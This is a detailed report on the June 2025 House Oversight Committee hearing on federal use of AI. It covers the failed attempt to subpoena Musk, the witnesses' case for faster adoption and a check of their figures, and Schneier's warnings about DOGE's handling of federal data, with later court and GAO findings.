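# "The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence": The House Oversight Committee Hearing of June 5, 2025

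## The hearing, its witnesses and the vote on calling Elon Musk

On June 5, 2025, the US House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform held a hearing titled "The Federal Government ...". Five witnesses told the committee how federal agencies should buy and use AI, and what could go wrong. Much of the argument, however, was about Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting and technology initiative. Musk, the public face of DOGE, had announced his departure from government the week before. Democrats tried to summon him before any witness spoke, but Republicans voted down the attempt.

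The Oversight Committee is the House's main investigative committee. It also drafts legislation on how the executive branch runs itself, including the civil service, purchasing and information technology, so its responsibilities include federal use of AI. At a hearing, members can question witnesses under oath and put documents on the record, and they can send written questions afterwards. They cannot order an agency to adopt or switch off a system, which requires a law or a decision by the administration. Witnesses normally come by invitation. If someone declines, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear. Under the committee's rules, the chairman can issue one alone, but members of the minority have to propose one and win a vote.

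### The policy setting

Federal policy on AI had changed direction in the months before the hearing. On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the stated goal of federal policy and required officials to review agency actions taken under Biden's order. It also gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

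In April the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, followed with two memos to agencies. In M-25-21, on the use of AI, the office told agencies to remove obstacles to adoption but still required minimum safeguards for "high-impact" systems, those that significantly affect people's rights or safety. In M-25-22, on purchasing, it asked agencies to keep competition open, avoid dependence on a single supplier and favour American products.

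Speakers differed on how sharply the new policy broke with Biden's. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who opened the hearing, called it a refreshing reversal of his "heavy-handed" approach. Adam Thierer, a witness, shared her view of Biden's order, which he thought "fear-based", but told members that some of its practices for agencies were fine and that Trump had kept them, including the appointment of AI officers. James Comer of Kentucky, the committee's Republican chairman, wrote in his *Statement for the Record* (2025) that members eagerly awaited the Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, nearly seven weeks after the hearing.

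Mace, who led the subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology, presided in place of Comer, the committee's chairman, and entered Comer's statement into the record. Comer is not on the attendance list in the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the Washington Examiner reported in *House Oversight Democrats fail to subpoena Musk again* that he was absent. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia took over the chair later in the session, and John McGuire of Virginia closed the hearing at 2 p.m., four hours after it began.

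### The witnesses and their interests

The Republican majority called four witnesses and the Democrats called one. Two of the Republicans' witnesses ran companies that sell AI products, and both said they wanted the government's business.

Bhavin Shah was the founder and chief executive of Moveworks, whose chat-based assistant answers office workers' questions about IT and personnel matters and carries out tasks such as booking leave. He said it reached 5 million employees in 350 organisations, including several local governments, but that federal agencies' enthusiasm had not led to purchases. Shah spoke for small, young companies that lose out to "large incumbents" under federal buying rules. He did not mention aloud that ServiceNow, a major vendor of workplace software that already supplied federal agencies, had agreed in March 2025 to buy Moveworks for $2.85 billion. The sale was still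 pending when he testified. His complaints about procurement may still be right, but members who thought Moveworks was an independent start-up did not fully know who stood to gain.

Linda Miller had spent ten years at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, and had helped lead the federal committee that tracked fraud in pandemic spending. She was now founder and chief growth officer of TrackLight, which sells fraud detection for government programmes. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, described his bill to raise the amounts agencies may spend under simplified purchasing rules. Miller replied that it would greatly help small technology companies and cited her own firm's difficulties. When William Timmons of South Carolina asked about checking the identity of people who claim benefits, she said her company's software did this.

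Yll Bajraktari was president of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded in 2021 to work on technological competition with China. He had earlier been chief of staff to Trump's national security adviser H.R. McMaster. His testimony treated federal adoption of AI chiefly as part of the competition with China. Thierer was a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited regulation. Two weeks earlier he had testified to another House committee about the proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Melanie Stansbury, a New Mexico Democrat, asked whether he had helped to develop the moratorium clause. "Not that language," he answered, adding that he had written about such moratoria since the 1990s.

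Bruce Schneier, the Democrats' witness, had worked in cryptography and computer security since the early 1990s and taught at the Harvard Kennedy School. He too mentioned commercial interests, saying that he consulted, started companies and had a book on AI and democratic government due out in October. In his opening statement, he warned about DOGE's handling of federal data.

No witness worked for a federal agency or came from DOGE, a serious gap in a hearing about what agencies were doing with AI. Members heard about current federal practice from vendors, former officials and outside analysts, who drew partly on press reports. When Robert Garcia, Ayanna Pressley or McGuire asked about particular departments, the witnesses could often answer only in general terms.

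### The motion to subpoena Musk

Comer, in his written statement, and Mace, in her opening speech, both wanted AI to make government cheaper and faster, and both blamed old computer systems, slow purchasing and badly kept data for holding it back. Both also cited the committee's bipartisan record, in particular a bill on federal AI governance that Comer had introduced with Jamie Raskin, then the committee's senior Democrat. Mace announced that she was reintroducing her AI Training Extension Act, which would expand AI training for federal employees.

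Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts answered for the Democrats. He was temporarily leading the committee's minority as acting ranking member because Gerry Connolly of Virginia had died two weeks earlier. Lynch agreed that modernising federal technology had long been a shared cause, but said members could not have their traditional conversation about it while ignoring DOGE.

Trump had set up DOGE by executive order on his first day in office. The order renamed the US Digital Service, a White House unit of technologists, and created a temporary organisation inside it to run until July 4, 2026. It also required every agency head to form a DOGE team. Musk's position was unclear. According to The Hill's *White House names interim DOGE administrator*, the White House told a court that he was technically an adviser to the president and not part of DOGE, then named Amy Gleason, a former Digital Service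 official, as its acting head. DOGE's work went well beyond technology. GovExec's *Lawmakers spar over DOGE as Republicans look to lock in cuts* (2025) reported that by late June 2025 DOGE had effectively shut down entire agencies, its savings had fallen far short of Musk's trillion-dollar goal, and its public tally of savings was full of errors.

Lynch accused Musk and DOGE of driving more than 275,000 federal employees from their jobs and of feeding Americans' personal information to unvetted AI software. He raised press allegations that Musk had used drugs, which Musk had denied. Musk had also just turned against the Republicans' tax and spending bill, calling it "a disgusting abomination", and Lynch suggested that Republicans might want to ask him why. He then moved that the committee subpoena Musk to testify.

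Mace suspended the proceedings to consult the parliamentarian. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, moved to table the motion, which would set it aside without a decision on its merits. House rules allow no debate on a motion to table, so Mace went straight to a voice vote and ruled that the ayes had won. Lynch demanded a recorded vote. Mace agreed, but the roll call did not start.

Lynch remarked that ten minutes had passed, then eleven, and Jasmine Crockett of Texas later said the delay had lasted almost fifteen. Axios, in *GOP blocks Democrats' latest effort to subpoena Musk* (2025), put the whole delay at about 20 minutes. Gross (2025), in *Congress hears of rewards, security risks of government use of AI*, described a 40-minute debate, which is hard to reconcile with the times members mentioned in the transcript. Mace also allowed no formal debate, and refused when Raja Krishnamoorthi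 of Illinois asked for ten minutes of it.

Mace said the committee was waiting for its clerk to fetch paperwork and take her seat. Lynch offered the Democrats' own clerk, but Mace turned him down. When Dave Min of California asked which rule prevented using that clerk, she cited committee practice. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, told Min that Democrats had lost the election and did not control the chamber. The Democrats said Mace was stalling because she would lose. Crockett listed Mace and five others as the only Republicans she had seen in the room when Lynch made his motion. House Oversight Democrats wrote in a press release that day, *Acting Ranking Member Lynch Moves to Subpoena Musk* (2025), that Republicans had suspended the hearing while they struggled to bring in their members.

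The evidence favours the Democrats' account. Mace ruled their questions out of order but never denied that her colleagues were missing, and Axios also attributed the delay to the gap in attendance. The roll call began just as Crockett said that the Republicans had finally arrived, and 21 of them voted. Crockett later put a photograph and an attendance sheet into the record without objection from Mace.

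The clerk announced 21 ayes and 19 noes, so the motion to table passed and the subpoena failed. Axios, Gross and the Washington Examiner all reported 21 to 20, but the names in the transcript's roll call match the clerk's count. The one Democrat who did not respond, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan, is not on the attendance list either. Some reports also confused the direction of the vote. An aye was a vote to drop the subpoena, but the trade outlet MeriTalk reported that Mace declared the "nays" the winners of the voice vote, and the Washington Examiner reported that the nays won the roll call.

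A prompt roll call might not have brought Musk before the committee. If Crockett counted correctly, 19 Democrats faced six Republicans at the start, and the motion to table would have failed. But the committee would still have had to debate the subpoena itself before voting on it, which could have given absent Republicans time to reach the room. Their party held 26 seats to the Democrats' 20. With a quick vote, the Democrats could probably have counted only on embarrassing the majority and forcing it to argue the question in public.

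Democrats had tried to subpoena Musk once before, on February 5, 2025, when Connolly sought a subpoena and Republicans blocked it (Bogardus, 2025). Axios reported that vote as 19 to 20, with the California Democrat Ro Khanna absent. Khanna attended in June and voted with his party.

### Who controls the subpoenas

Neither Musk nor anyone from DOGE appears to have testified to the committee since. Crockett tried again on June 24, 2025, in the committee's DOGE subcommittee, but GovExec reported that Republicans blocked that attempt too. The subject that day was how to make DOGE's cuts permanent, but Hill Heat's *Locking in the DOGE Cuts* (2025) lists four witnesses, all from policy organisations.

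Without subpoenas, the Democrats relied on voluntary requests and their own events. Several of them held a hearing in Fairfax County, Virginia, on DOGE's effects (WTOP, *Congressional hearing in Northern Virginia spotlights impact of deep government cuts*, 2026). In March, Garcia (2026), the California Democrat who was by then ranking member, wrote to ask a former DOGE employee for a voluntary transcribed interview about Social Security data. As late as September, two members were calling on a different committee to hear Musk, after the GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had significantly overstated its DOGE savings (House Homeland Security Democrats, *Walkinshaw, Thompson Demand Elon Musk Testify Under Oath*, 2026).

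Democrats won the House in the elections of November 3, 2026, and will take control in January 2027. Skinner (2026), in *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump*, reported that Garcia is poised to become chairman, with substantial power to issue subpoenas. If the new committee keeps the current rules, he can then summon Musk without a roll call vote. The White House counsel has already written to Garcia that the administration would not be "cowed by unlawful process".

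Whether Garcia will use that power on Musk is less certain. Crockett had promised that her party would subpoena him if it won, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jasmine Crockett says Dems will subpoena Elon Musk*. In June 2026, Neukam's *Democrats Vow 'Day One’ Epstein Hearings if They Flip House* (2026) listed cuts to the federal workforce among the investigations Garcia was planning. But on election night, House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Statement After Democrats Secure Majority* (2026) listed the priorities as the Trump family, corporate corruption, immigration enforcement and the Epstein files, and did not include Musk or DOGE among them.

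## The case for faster adoption of AI in federal agencies

After the vote on Musk, the first four witnesses used their opening statements to urge agencies to adopt AI faster. They argued that it could make government cheaper, quicker and harder to defraud, and that slow adoption would weaken the United States against China. They blamed the delay mainly on old computers, scattered records, a shortage of skills and rules that slow purchasing.

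### Adoption and the race with China

Bajraktari asked members to imagine that the United States had failed to adopt electricity a century ago and left the advantage to its rivals. He thought the country still led in AI research and that its main weakness was slow adoption. He said China was spreading AI through its economy, society and armed forces, and cited its new $47.5 billion semiconductor fund and its research spending, which had tripled since 2012 to $500 billion in 2024.

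He made five proposals. The White House would set up a technology competitiveness council to coordinate strategy and push agencies to adopt AI. Congress would spend more on AI research. It would also lift green card caps for top scientists and engineers, while schools would teach AI literacy. The government would overhaul its purchasing and work more closely with allies on AI, 5G and cybersecurity.

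He wanted to double non-defence AI research spending to $32 billion "over time". The target came from the National Security Commission on AI, where he had been executive director. In 2021 the commission recommended doubling the budget every year until it reached $32 billion a year, a far larger increase than a single doubling.

His argument is weakest where it moves from the whole economy to federal agencies. Faster adoption by the armed forces could clearly affect the balance with China, but it is harder to see how a chatbot that answers office workers' IT questions would. Thierer also argued for speed because China, though behind the United States in building powerful models, might be winning at spreading its products and its government's values abroad. Burlison, the Missouri Republican, made a similar argument in the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial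 Intelligence and American Prosperity*, saying that the nations that integrate and master AI first will gain significant economic and military advantages.

When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked how the country could maintain its dominance, the last witness to answer called the US-China arms race "an overblown metaphor". He said that everyone used the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because Google had published it, and that everyone was also building on the model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Any dominance belonged to companies, he said, and governments could not contain the ideas.

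The House Oversight Committee's transcript attributes this answer to Thierer, but the speaker was almost certainly Schneier. Thierer had already answered Burchett's question and taken the opposite view, and Bajraktari, Shah and Miller had also answered, which left only Schneier. When McGuire later asked each witness whether the United States must have AI dominance, Schneier was the only one to say no: "I do not think it works that way anymore." The committee's summary of the hearing, *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists the other four replies to Burchett but omits this one.

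Schneier's point weakens Bajraktari's hope of slowing China down more than it weakens his case for adoption. If every country can get good models, how well each one uses them matters more.

### Old systems, scattered records and missing skills

Mace's example of a legacy system, meaning old technology that an agency still depends on, was the IRS's individual master file. It dates from the 1960s and runs on the COBOL programming language, and every tax refund still depends on it. Thierer quoted a bipartisan House task force as saying that the government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology and cybersecurity, about 80% of it on operating legacy systems. Mace said the money was keeping "1970s systems on life support". That is an overstatement, because the percentage comes from the GAO, which uses it for the cost of operating and maintaining all existing technology, old or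 new. Agencies would still have to pay much of that cost after replacing their oldest systems.

The witnesses differed on whether agencies had to modernise before using AI. Bajraktari told McGuire that they needed modern infrastructure first. Shah described AI as a "front door" to the hundreds of systems that government staff use, some of them only once or twice a year. An employee would ask for something in ordinary language, and the assistant would find the right system and carry out the task. Earlier automation broke when something changed in the underlying systems, he said, but AI agents could adapt. This would let agencies start sooner, though they would still pay to run the old systems.

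Miller was more worried about the data. She said agencies collect it badly and don't share it even between their own programmes. In one state, a company applied for the same grant 13 times in neighbouring counties and got it, because nobody compared the applications. One of TrackLight's federal clients did not know whom its money ultimately reached. TrackLight used AI to search the minutes of board meetings and found hundreds of vendors that the agency had been paying without knowing it. Miller also wanted Congress to loosen the privacy laws that restrict data sharing, but Schneier's testimony included reasons not to.

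Mace proposed to improve skills through her AI Training Extension Act. A 2022 law already required AI training for federal purchasing staff, and her bill would extend it to managers and to data and technology workers. When she asked each witness for the one change they would make tomorrow, Thierer named her bill. Democrats replied that the administration was driving away the people it needed. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a former White House technology adviser, said DOGE had fired the entire staff of 18F, a unit that helped agencies modernise and buy good tools. Training the remaining employees would not quickly replace that experience.

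In his written testimony to the House Oversight Committee, Thierer set out five priorities that covered most of this ground:

- easier purchasing of commercial systems;
- less paperwork for AI contracts, especially for small businesses and open-source providers;
- government data that AI systems can readily use;
- more AI talent and technical literacy inside agencies;
- better security and public trust.

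He added that agencies would need money for modernisation and that Congress should supervise the work closely.

### What it costs to sell to the government

Shah gave the most detailed account of the buying rules. Moveworks had spent three and a half years and more than $8.5 million on FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services before agencies may use them. About $600,000 of the money went to consultants who helped the company understand the process.

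After all this, Moveworks had only reached "FedRAMP-ready" status, which means that an independent assessor has judged a service likely to pass the full review, but it is not yet authorised. Miller mistakenly told members that Shah had succeeded in getting his company certified. The month after the hearing, Moveworks reached the next stage, "In Process", in which a company is actively working towards authorisation, usually with an agency. Barrett (2025) announced this in *Why Achieving FedRAMP® "In Process" Represents a Critical Milestone*.

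Moveworks received full authorisation in February 2026, according to *Moveworks achieves FedRAMP® Moderate authorization* (Hasse, 2026). The authorisation gives agencies a security file they can reuse instead of each starting a review from scratch, and it commits the company to continuous monitoring. The process therefore took more than four years, longer than members would have gathered from Shah's testimony.

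Shah's example is good evidence that FedRAMP is slow and expensive, but weaker evidence that the money was wasted. He told Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, that the process also produced "amazing" recommendations on infrastructure, software and procedures that helped keep data secure. Some of the $8.5 million therefore paid for better security, though he did not say how much. A large supplier can spread that cost over many federal contracts, while a start-up has to find the money before it has won any.

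The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, had begun overhauling the program in March 2025. Under the new approach, FedRAMP 20x, automated checks replace much of the written documentation, and some companies can apply without an agency sponsor. Miller called the overhaul a step in the right direction.

Shah also complained about resellers, the middlemen through whom small companies often have to sell, and about multi-year contracts that favour established suppliers. A purchase could take two years. He recommended quick trials modelled on a Navy programme and suggested that smaller agencies act as test beds. Some agencies were already using AI under the existing rules. News From The States reported that the health department was using approved AI to track disease outbreaks and the Department of Veterans Affairs to help predict suicide risk.

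Burlison's answer was the FIT Procurement Act, which he said had passed the House in the previous Congress and which he planned to reintroduce. It would make three changes:

- The simplified acquisition threshold, below which agencies can use lighter purchasing procedures, would rise from $250,000 to $500,000.
- The micro-purchase threshold, below which an official can usually buy without seeking competing quotes, would rise from $10,000 to $25,000.
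- Agencies could pay in advance for subscription software, which is how companies now sell much of it.

A routine inflation adjustment in October 2025 raised the thresholds part of the way, to $350,000 and $15,000. The higher limits make it easier for an agency to pay for a small trial, but they do not reduce the cost of FedRAMP, the barrier Shah described in most detail.

### Sandboxes and fraud detection

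Miller doubted that Congress could fix these problems quickly, because replacing old systems and rewriting the purchasing rules would take years. Federal law and guidance already contained almost 25 requirements on AI, she said. Agencies had listed their AI uses and appointed responsible officials, yet adoption remained "anemic". She feared that the requirements had mostly created more compliance work.

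She therefore proposed regulatory sandboxes, controlled trials in which Congress would suspend some rules so that agencies could test AI. In her written statement, *Testimony of Linda Miller* (2025), she asked Congress to fund pilots in purchasing, grant-making and preventing wrong payments. Agencies would measure the outcomes and report them to Congress. She warned agencies not to boast about speed if the results were inaccurate.

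This is a sensible way to find out whether a tool works, but its safety depends on which rules Congress suspends, and Miller did not list them. Skipping a redundant form puts few people at risk, but dropping a check on decisions about benefits could do real harm. Miller also wanted Congress to require responsible AI practices, and told Scott Perry of Pennsylvania that agencies should be "slow and deliberate enough" with sensitive information.

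Miller's main example was fraud detection. Staff who review grant applications often search websites by hand, one after another. An AI system can search the same public information in seconds for signs of a shell company, such as an address that many applicants share. Some inspectors general had said their backlogs of pandemic fraud cases could take well over a decade to sort, and Miller wrote that AI could process them in months. When McGuire asked about checks at the Treasury, which makes most federal payments, Miller said agencies should also look for fraud earlier, before approving an application. Schneier agreed and suggested tax fraud as another good target.

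Miller's argument about incentives applies whatever software an agency uses. A bank buys fraud detection because it expects to save more than it spends. Managers of government programmes who do not look for fraud find little of it and can then report that they have no problem, so better software alone would not give them a reason to look.

### Testing the numbers

According to *Schneier Tries to Rip the Rose-Colored AI Glasses from the Eyes*, Schneier later complained that the other witnesses mostly praised AI and sometimes promoted their own companies. Several of the hearing's most striking estimates did come from organisations that sell AI or advise on it.

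The largest estimate came from Accenture, a consulting firm that sells technology services, including AI, to federal agencies. It said AI could bring the federal government productivity gains worth up to $532 billion a year by 2028. Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, teased Thierer about the precision of the number and asked which agencies would produce the savings. Thierer named Defense, State and Homeland Security but could not break the total down by agency. He said it also reflected wider productivity gains from AI in the private sector.

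Accenture's $532 billion estimate must include more than savings in staff time. The Congressional Budget Office put the pay and benefits of all federal civilian employees at about $271 billion in 2022, so agencies could not save $532 billion in staff time even if AI did every civilian job. *House Oversight Letter 652025* (Richards, 2025), sent to the committee, listed the estimate among the findings of a US Chamber of Commerce report without mentioning Accenture. Members could easily have mistaken one consulting firm's projection for two separate results.

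Thierer cited evidence from Britain, where the government had just reported that civil servants who tried AI tools saved about two weeks a year and that 82% wanted to keep using the tools. Some 20,000 employees took part, using Microsoft's Copilot. They estimated their own time savings, however, and people can misjudge how long a task would otherwise have taken. A later evaluation by Britain's Department for Business and Trade found that users were satisfied, but it found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

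Miller, citing the GAO, said that the government loses more than half a trillion dollars a year to fraud. That figure matches the top of the GAO's 2024 estimate, which ranged from $233 billion to $521 billion a year, and Miller told Grothman that she thought the true figure was higher still. The GAO used data on detected and suspected fraud from 2018 to 2022 and ran simulations to account for undetected fraud. Those years included the pandemic, when fraud was unusually high. Even the low end of the range is a huge loss, but the estimate doesn't show how much of it AI could prevent.

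Timmons, the South Carolina Republican, said that a Missouri pilot that checked Medicaid applicants' income electronically had produced a 17% reduction, and that similar checks across the government could save about $150 billion. Such a reduction is a saving only if the people who lost benefits were ineligible, and he gave no error rate.

Shah's best-known local example was Glendale, Arizona, which he said had earned a 514% return on its investment in Moveworks. He told Virginia Foxx of North Carolina that the city had saved 3,500 hours of employees' time, and later told Andy Biggs of Arizona that it saved 3,500 hours each month, which would equal the work of about 20 full-time employees. The source, Nucleus Research's *Moveworks ROI case study* (2024), gives more than 3,500 hours a year, so the monthly figure was about 12 times too high.

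The savings were modest, but a percentage return can be very high when the investment is small. Nucleus Research, which publishes studies of the returns on business software, valued the hours at just over $85,000 a year. The chatbot also did the work of one service agent, which saved another $121,500. Moveworks' *AI saves one city over three thousand hours annually* describes an unnamed western city with more than 1,500 employees. If that city is Glendale, as seems likely, each employee saved a little over two hours a year at most.

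Moveworks also commissioned a broader study from the research firm Forrester, the *Total Economic Impact Study™*. Based on interviews with five customers, the study estimated a return of 256% over three years, which is half the Glendale percentage but still good if it holds up. These results support a trial of such software in federal offices, but they are a poor guide to what AI would save in a benefits programme or a tax agency, where the work is very different.

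### Whose jobs would AI take?

Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's Democratic delegate, said that callers to the Social Security Administration were waiting 98 minutes and that the agency wanted to cut another 7,000 employees and use AI for calls. She asked Miller whether AI alone could replace federal workers. Miller replied, "Absolutely not," and said that AI should take over routine work and free people for more skilled tasks.

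Khanna, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, asked about jobs in general. Schneier expected AI to displace people, beginning with junior professionals such as low-level lawyers. That would create a further problem, because senior lawyers learn their trade by doing junior work. Thierer was more hopeful. He said that ten years earlier, forecasters had put radiologists at the top of the list of jobs that would disappear, yet there were now more radiologists than ever, and they used AI.

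Khanna answered that unemployment among graduates in their twenties was 15%, and Miller later repeated the figure. It appears far too high. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent graduates at just under 6% in early 2025.

The sharpest questions came from Crane, an Arizona Republican, who quoted a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He asked Shah whether it bothered him that his technology would destroy tens of millions of jobs. Shah said that he had not seen Amodei's calculations but agreed that computers would take over low-paid entry-level work. He said that workers would need new skills and that most of his customers had hired more people as they grew. Moveworks (2025) repeated the point about its customers in a blog post after the hearing. Miller,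 however, told Crane that AI would displace many people and that the country did not have the training to give them new jobs.

Shah's examples partly weaken his argument. He said Broadcom had grown from 10,000 to 50,000 employees without adding support staff, which means it avoided the support jobs that such growth would normally create. A growing company can offer displaced workers other jobs, but a federal agency with a shrinking budget may employ fewer people. Private companies' hiring is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in government.

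### Federal adoption since the hearing

Federal use of AI was already growing when the witnesses called for faster adoption. Thierer's written testimony cited a count of more than 1,700 uses in December 2024, and Pressley, the Massachusetts Democrat, told the hearing there were more than 2,000. These counts do not show how many employees rely on each system or how well it works.

In August 2025, two months after the hearing, the General Services Administration agreed government-wide prices with AI suppliers. Each agency could buy a year of OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1, and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. Agencies no longer had to negotiate separately, which removed one of the delays the witnesses had described. The deals did little for the small companies Shah had spoken for, since few start-ups could afford to give their products away in the hope of later sales.

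The House Oversight Committee has also turned to the dangers of AI. Its *Defend, Detect, Disclose* announced a joint hearing of two subcommittees, set for December 2, 2026, on how to respond to cyber incidents in which attackers use AI.

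## The case for caution: DOGE, federal data and trust in AI systems

Schneier, the last witness to speak, addressed a different subject from the others. He wrote in *Hearing on the Federal Government and AI* (2025) that the Democrats had asked him to discuss DOGE and the danger of moving federal data out of agencies and into AI systems. He told members that DOGE was creating an "unprecedented security risk" through careless security and too much trust in AI to do people's work. No Republican questioned him about DOGE. The House Oversight Committee's *Wrap Up* (2025), published the next day, quotes the other four witnesses but does not mention Schneier.

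### How careless security exposes data

Agencies protect sensitive records with access controls, which determine who may open a file, and audit logs, which record who opened, copied or changed it. In *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform*, Schneier accused DOGE staff of removing both, making copies of records that nobody monitored, and skipping background checks on people with access.

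Weaker access controls let a thief with one stolen password reach more records. Without logs, investigators cannot tell what the thief copied or altered. Exfiltration, or moving data out of the system meant to protect it, leaves a copy outside the agency's remaining defences. Data consolidation, or joining records that agencies hold separately, makes every break-in more valuable to the thief. Schneier compared a well-run system to an office building in which each key opens one room. He wrote that DOGE wanted to put everything into one large room and give many agencies a key.

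Schneier expected adversaries to use the data for coercion. A tax return can reveal a home address or the name of a child's school, and medical records can reveal treatment for drug use. A foreign government could use such details to blackmail an official, or search financial records for someone who might take a bribe. It could also target the official's relatives or staff. In a war, Schneier said, an enemy might start by emptying every general's bank account, because their families' distress would distract the generals.

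An intruder who can change records also creates a risk of data poisoning, in which false entries can corrupt an AI system that learns from the records or uses them to make decisions. Once agencies have joined their databases, one false entry could cause a person to lose benefits from several programmes.

Errors can also spread without an intruder. Schneier's example was DOGE's claim that 150-year-olds were collecting Social Security, which he blamed on the way old COBOL programs handled dates. Missing death records are a more likely explanation. In 2023 the Social Security Administration's inspector general found about 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded date of death, almost none of whom were receiving payments from the agency.

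Training AI on private data carries a further risk, because a model can memorise parts of that data. Researchers have extracted private details from trained models, and deleting the original file does not remove those details from the model. Lateefah Simon, a California Democrat, said that the health AI companies she had met used only records stripped of identifying details. Schneier replied that the government knew how to do this too, and that the Census Bureau had a whole programme for it, but that DOGE "chose not to".

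For scale, Schneier pointed to the theft that the Office of Personnel Management discovered in 2015. Chinese hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including security clearance applications. He thought continuous access would be far worse. An intruder with live access sees every update and may be able to alter the records, whereas a stolen copy goes out of date.

The reasoning is sound, but Schneier had no proof that a foreign government had copied the data DOGE handled, whereas investigators had confirmed the 2015 theft. He told members to "assume" that adversaries had the data, which is a sensible rule for deciding what to repair.

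### Facts, press reports and guesses in June 2025

By the time of the hearing, court records and official statements had established that DOGE staff had wide access to federal data. They could read records in Treasury systems that handle trillions of dollars in payments, and one staff member briefly had permission to change data. Trump had also signed an executive order on March 20, 2025, directing agencies to share unclassified records and eliminate "information silos".

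Several Democrats went further than this evidence. Summer Lee of Pennsylvania said Trump had chosen Palantir, a data-analysis company co-founded by the Republican donor Peter Thiel, to run a "master data base". Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said the government was hiring Palantir to build AI-powered profiles of every American. The New York Times had reported on May 30 that several agencies were adopting Palantir's software, which could make it easier to merge their data. Palantir denied it was building a master database. Whistleblowers had told the committee's Democrats that DOGE was working on a cross-agency database, but nobody had produced one covering every American.

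The administration has since consolidated particular sets of records, though this is much narrower than compiling a profile of everyone. For example, the Department of Homeland Security connected its system for checking immigration status to Social Security data so that states can check whether voters are citizens.

The claim about Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, also came from the press. Reuters had reported in May, citing unnamed sources, that DOGE was using Grok to analyse government data. Reuters could not establish which data, and the Department of Homeland Security denied that DOGE had pushed its staff to use particular tools. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, asked what harm people faced from this, and Schneier began his answer with "Well, we do not know."

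The research institute Data & Society made a similar claim to the committee. Its *Statement for the Record* (2025), by Alice Marwick and Brian Chen, states that DOGE staff had uploaded personal data to Grok and to Meta's Llama model, where the data might have become training material. However, Wired had reported that DOGE appeared to run Llama on local machines, which would not have sent the data to Meta.

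In his most alarming example, Schneier told Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, of "a Russian actor going in after a DOGE employee using their credentials". He wrote, more accurately, in his testimony that the system had blocked the login attempts.

The story came from Daniel Berulis, an IT specialist at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers. In a whistleblower disclosure in April 2025, he said that someone using a Russian internet address had tried to log in with the correct username and password of a new DOGE account. Some attempts came within 15 minutes after DOGE staff created the accounts. The board's system rejected them because it did not accept logins from abroad.

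If Berulis was right, somebody had obtained a working password almost at once, which is serious even though the login failed. But people can disguise their location online, so a Russian address does not prove that the hacker worked for the Russian government. The board denied that DOGE had been given access and said it had found no breach. The GAO later found no evidence that DOGE staff had used the board's personnel systems between April 16 and July 25, 2025. That period began the day after NPR published Berulis's account, so the finding does not cover what happened earlier.

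### What courts and auditors found later

On June 6, 2025, the day after the hearing, the Supreme Court allowed DOGE staff to use Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued. A lower court had restricted that access. The order did not decide whether the access was legal, and the three liberal justices dissented.

Three days later, a federal judge in New York found that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had probably broken the Privacy Act by opening its records to DOGE. Schneier had written a sworn declaration for that case. But in August, an appeals court in Virginia threw out another judge's limits on DOGE's access at three agencies, including OPM. Schneier had flatly told members that DOGE's conduct was illegal, but judges were divided on that question.

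Stronger evidence about security came in August 2025, when Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint. He said that DOGE staff had copied a database with the personal details of more than 300 million people to a cloud system without independent security oversight. He did not report a theft, and the agency said it knew of no breach. Borges resigned soon afterwards.

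In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court in the Social Security case. It admitted that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. The agency could not determine what data they had put on the server or whether it was still there. A DOGE employee had also signed an agreement with a political group looking for voter fraud to overturn election results. The agency had found no evidence that the group received any data.

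These admissions support Schneier's claims that DOGE moved data outside normal protections and that nobody could fully reconstruct what had happened to it. They do not show that a foreign government has the data, or that xAI or Palantir trained a model on it.

In April 2026 the GAO reported that DOGE staff had received broad access to three Treasury payment systems without all the required security and privacy controls, and that one team member had failed to secure information properly as a result. The GAO made six recommendations. By September, the Treasury bureau responsible had carried out none of them.

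That month's report, GAO's *DOGE* (2026), covered six more agencies. Four of them said their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems but did not give auditors enough information to tell what the teams could see or change. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer the question. GAO auditors received signed security rules for five of the Education Department's six DOGE team members, but not for the sixth, despite repeated requests. Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate at all, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

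In November 2025 the head of the personnel office said that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body, and its temporary organisation formally ended on schedule in July 2026. But the wider DOGE Service and the teams inside agencies could continue. Hager (2025) reported in *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* that key DOGE members had already moved into permanent jobs at the Social Security Administration, some as its top technology officials.

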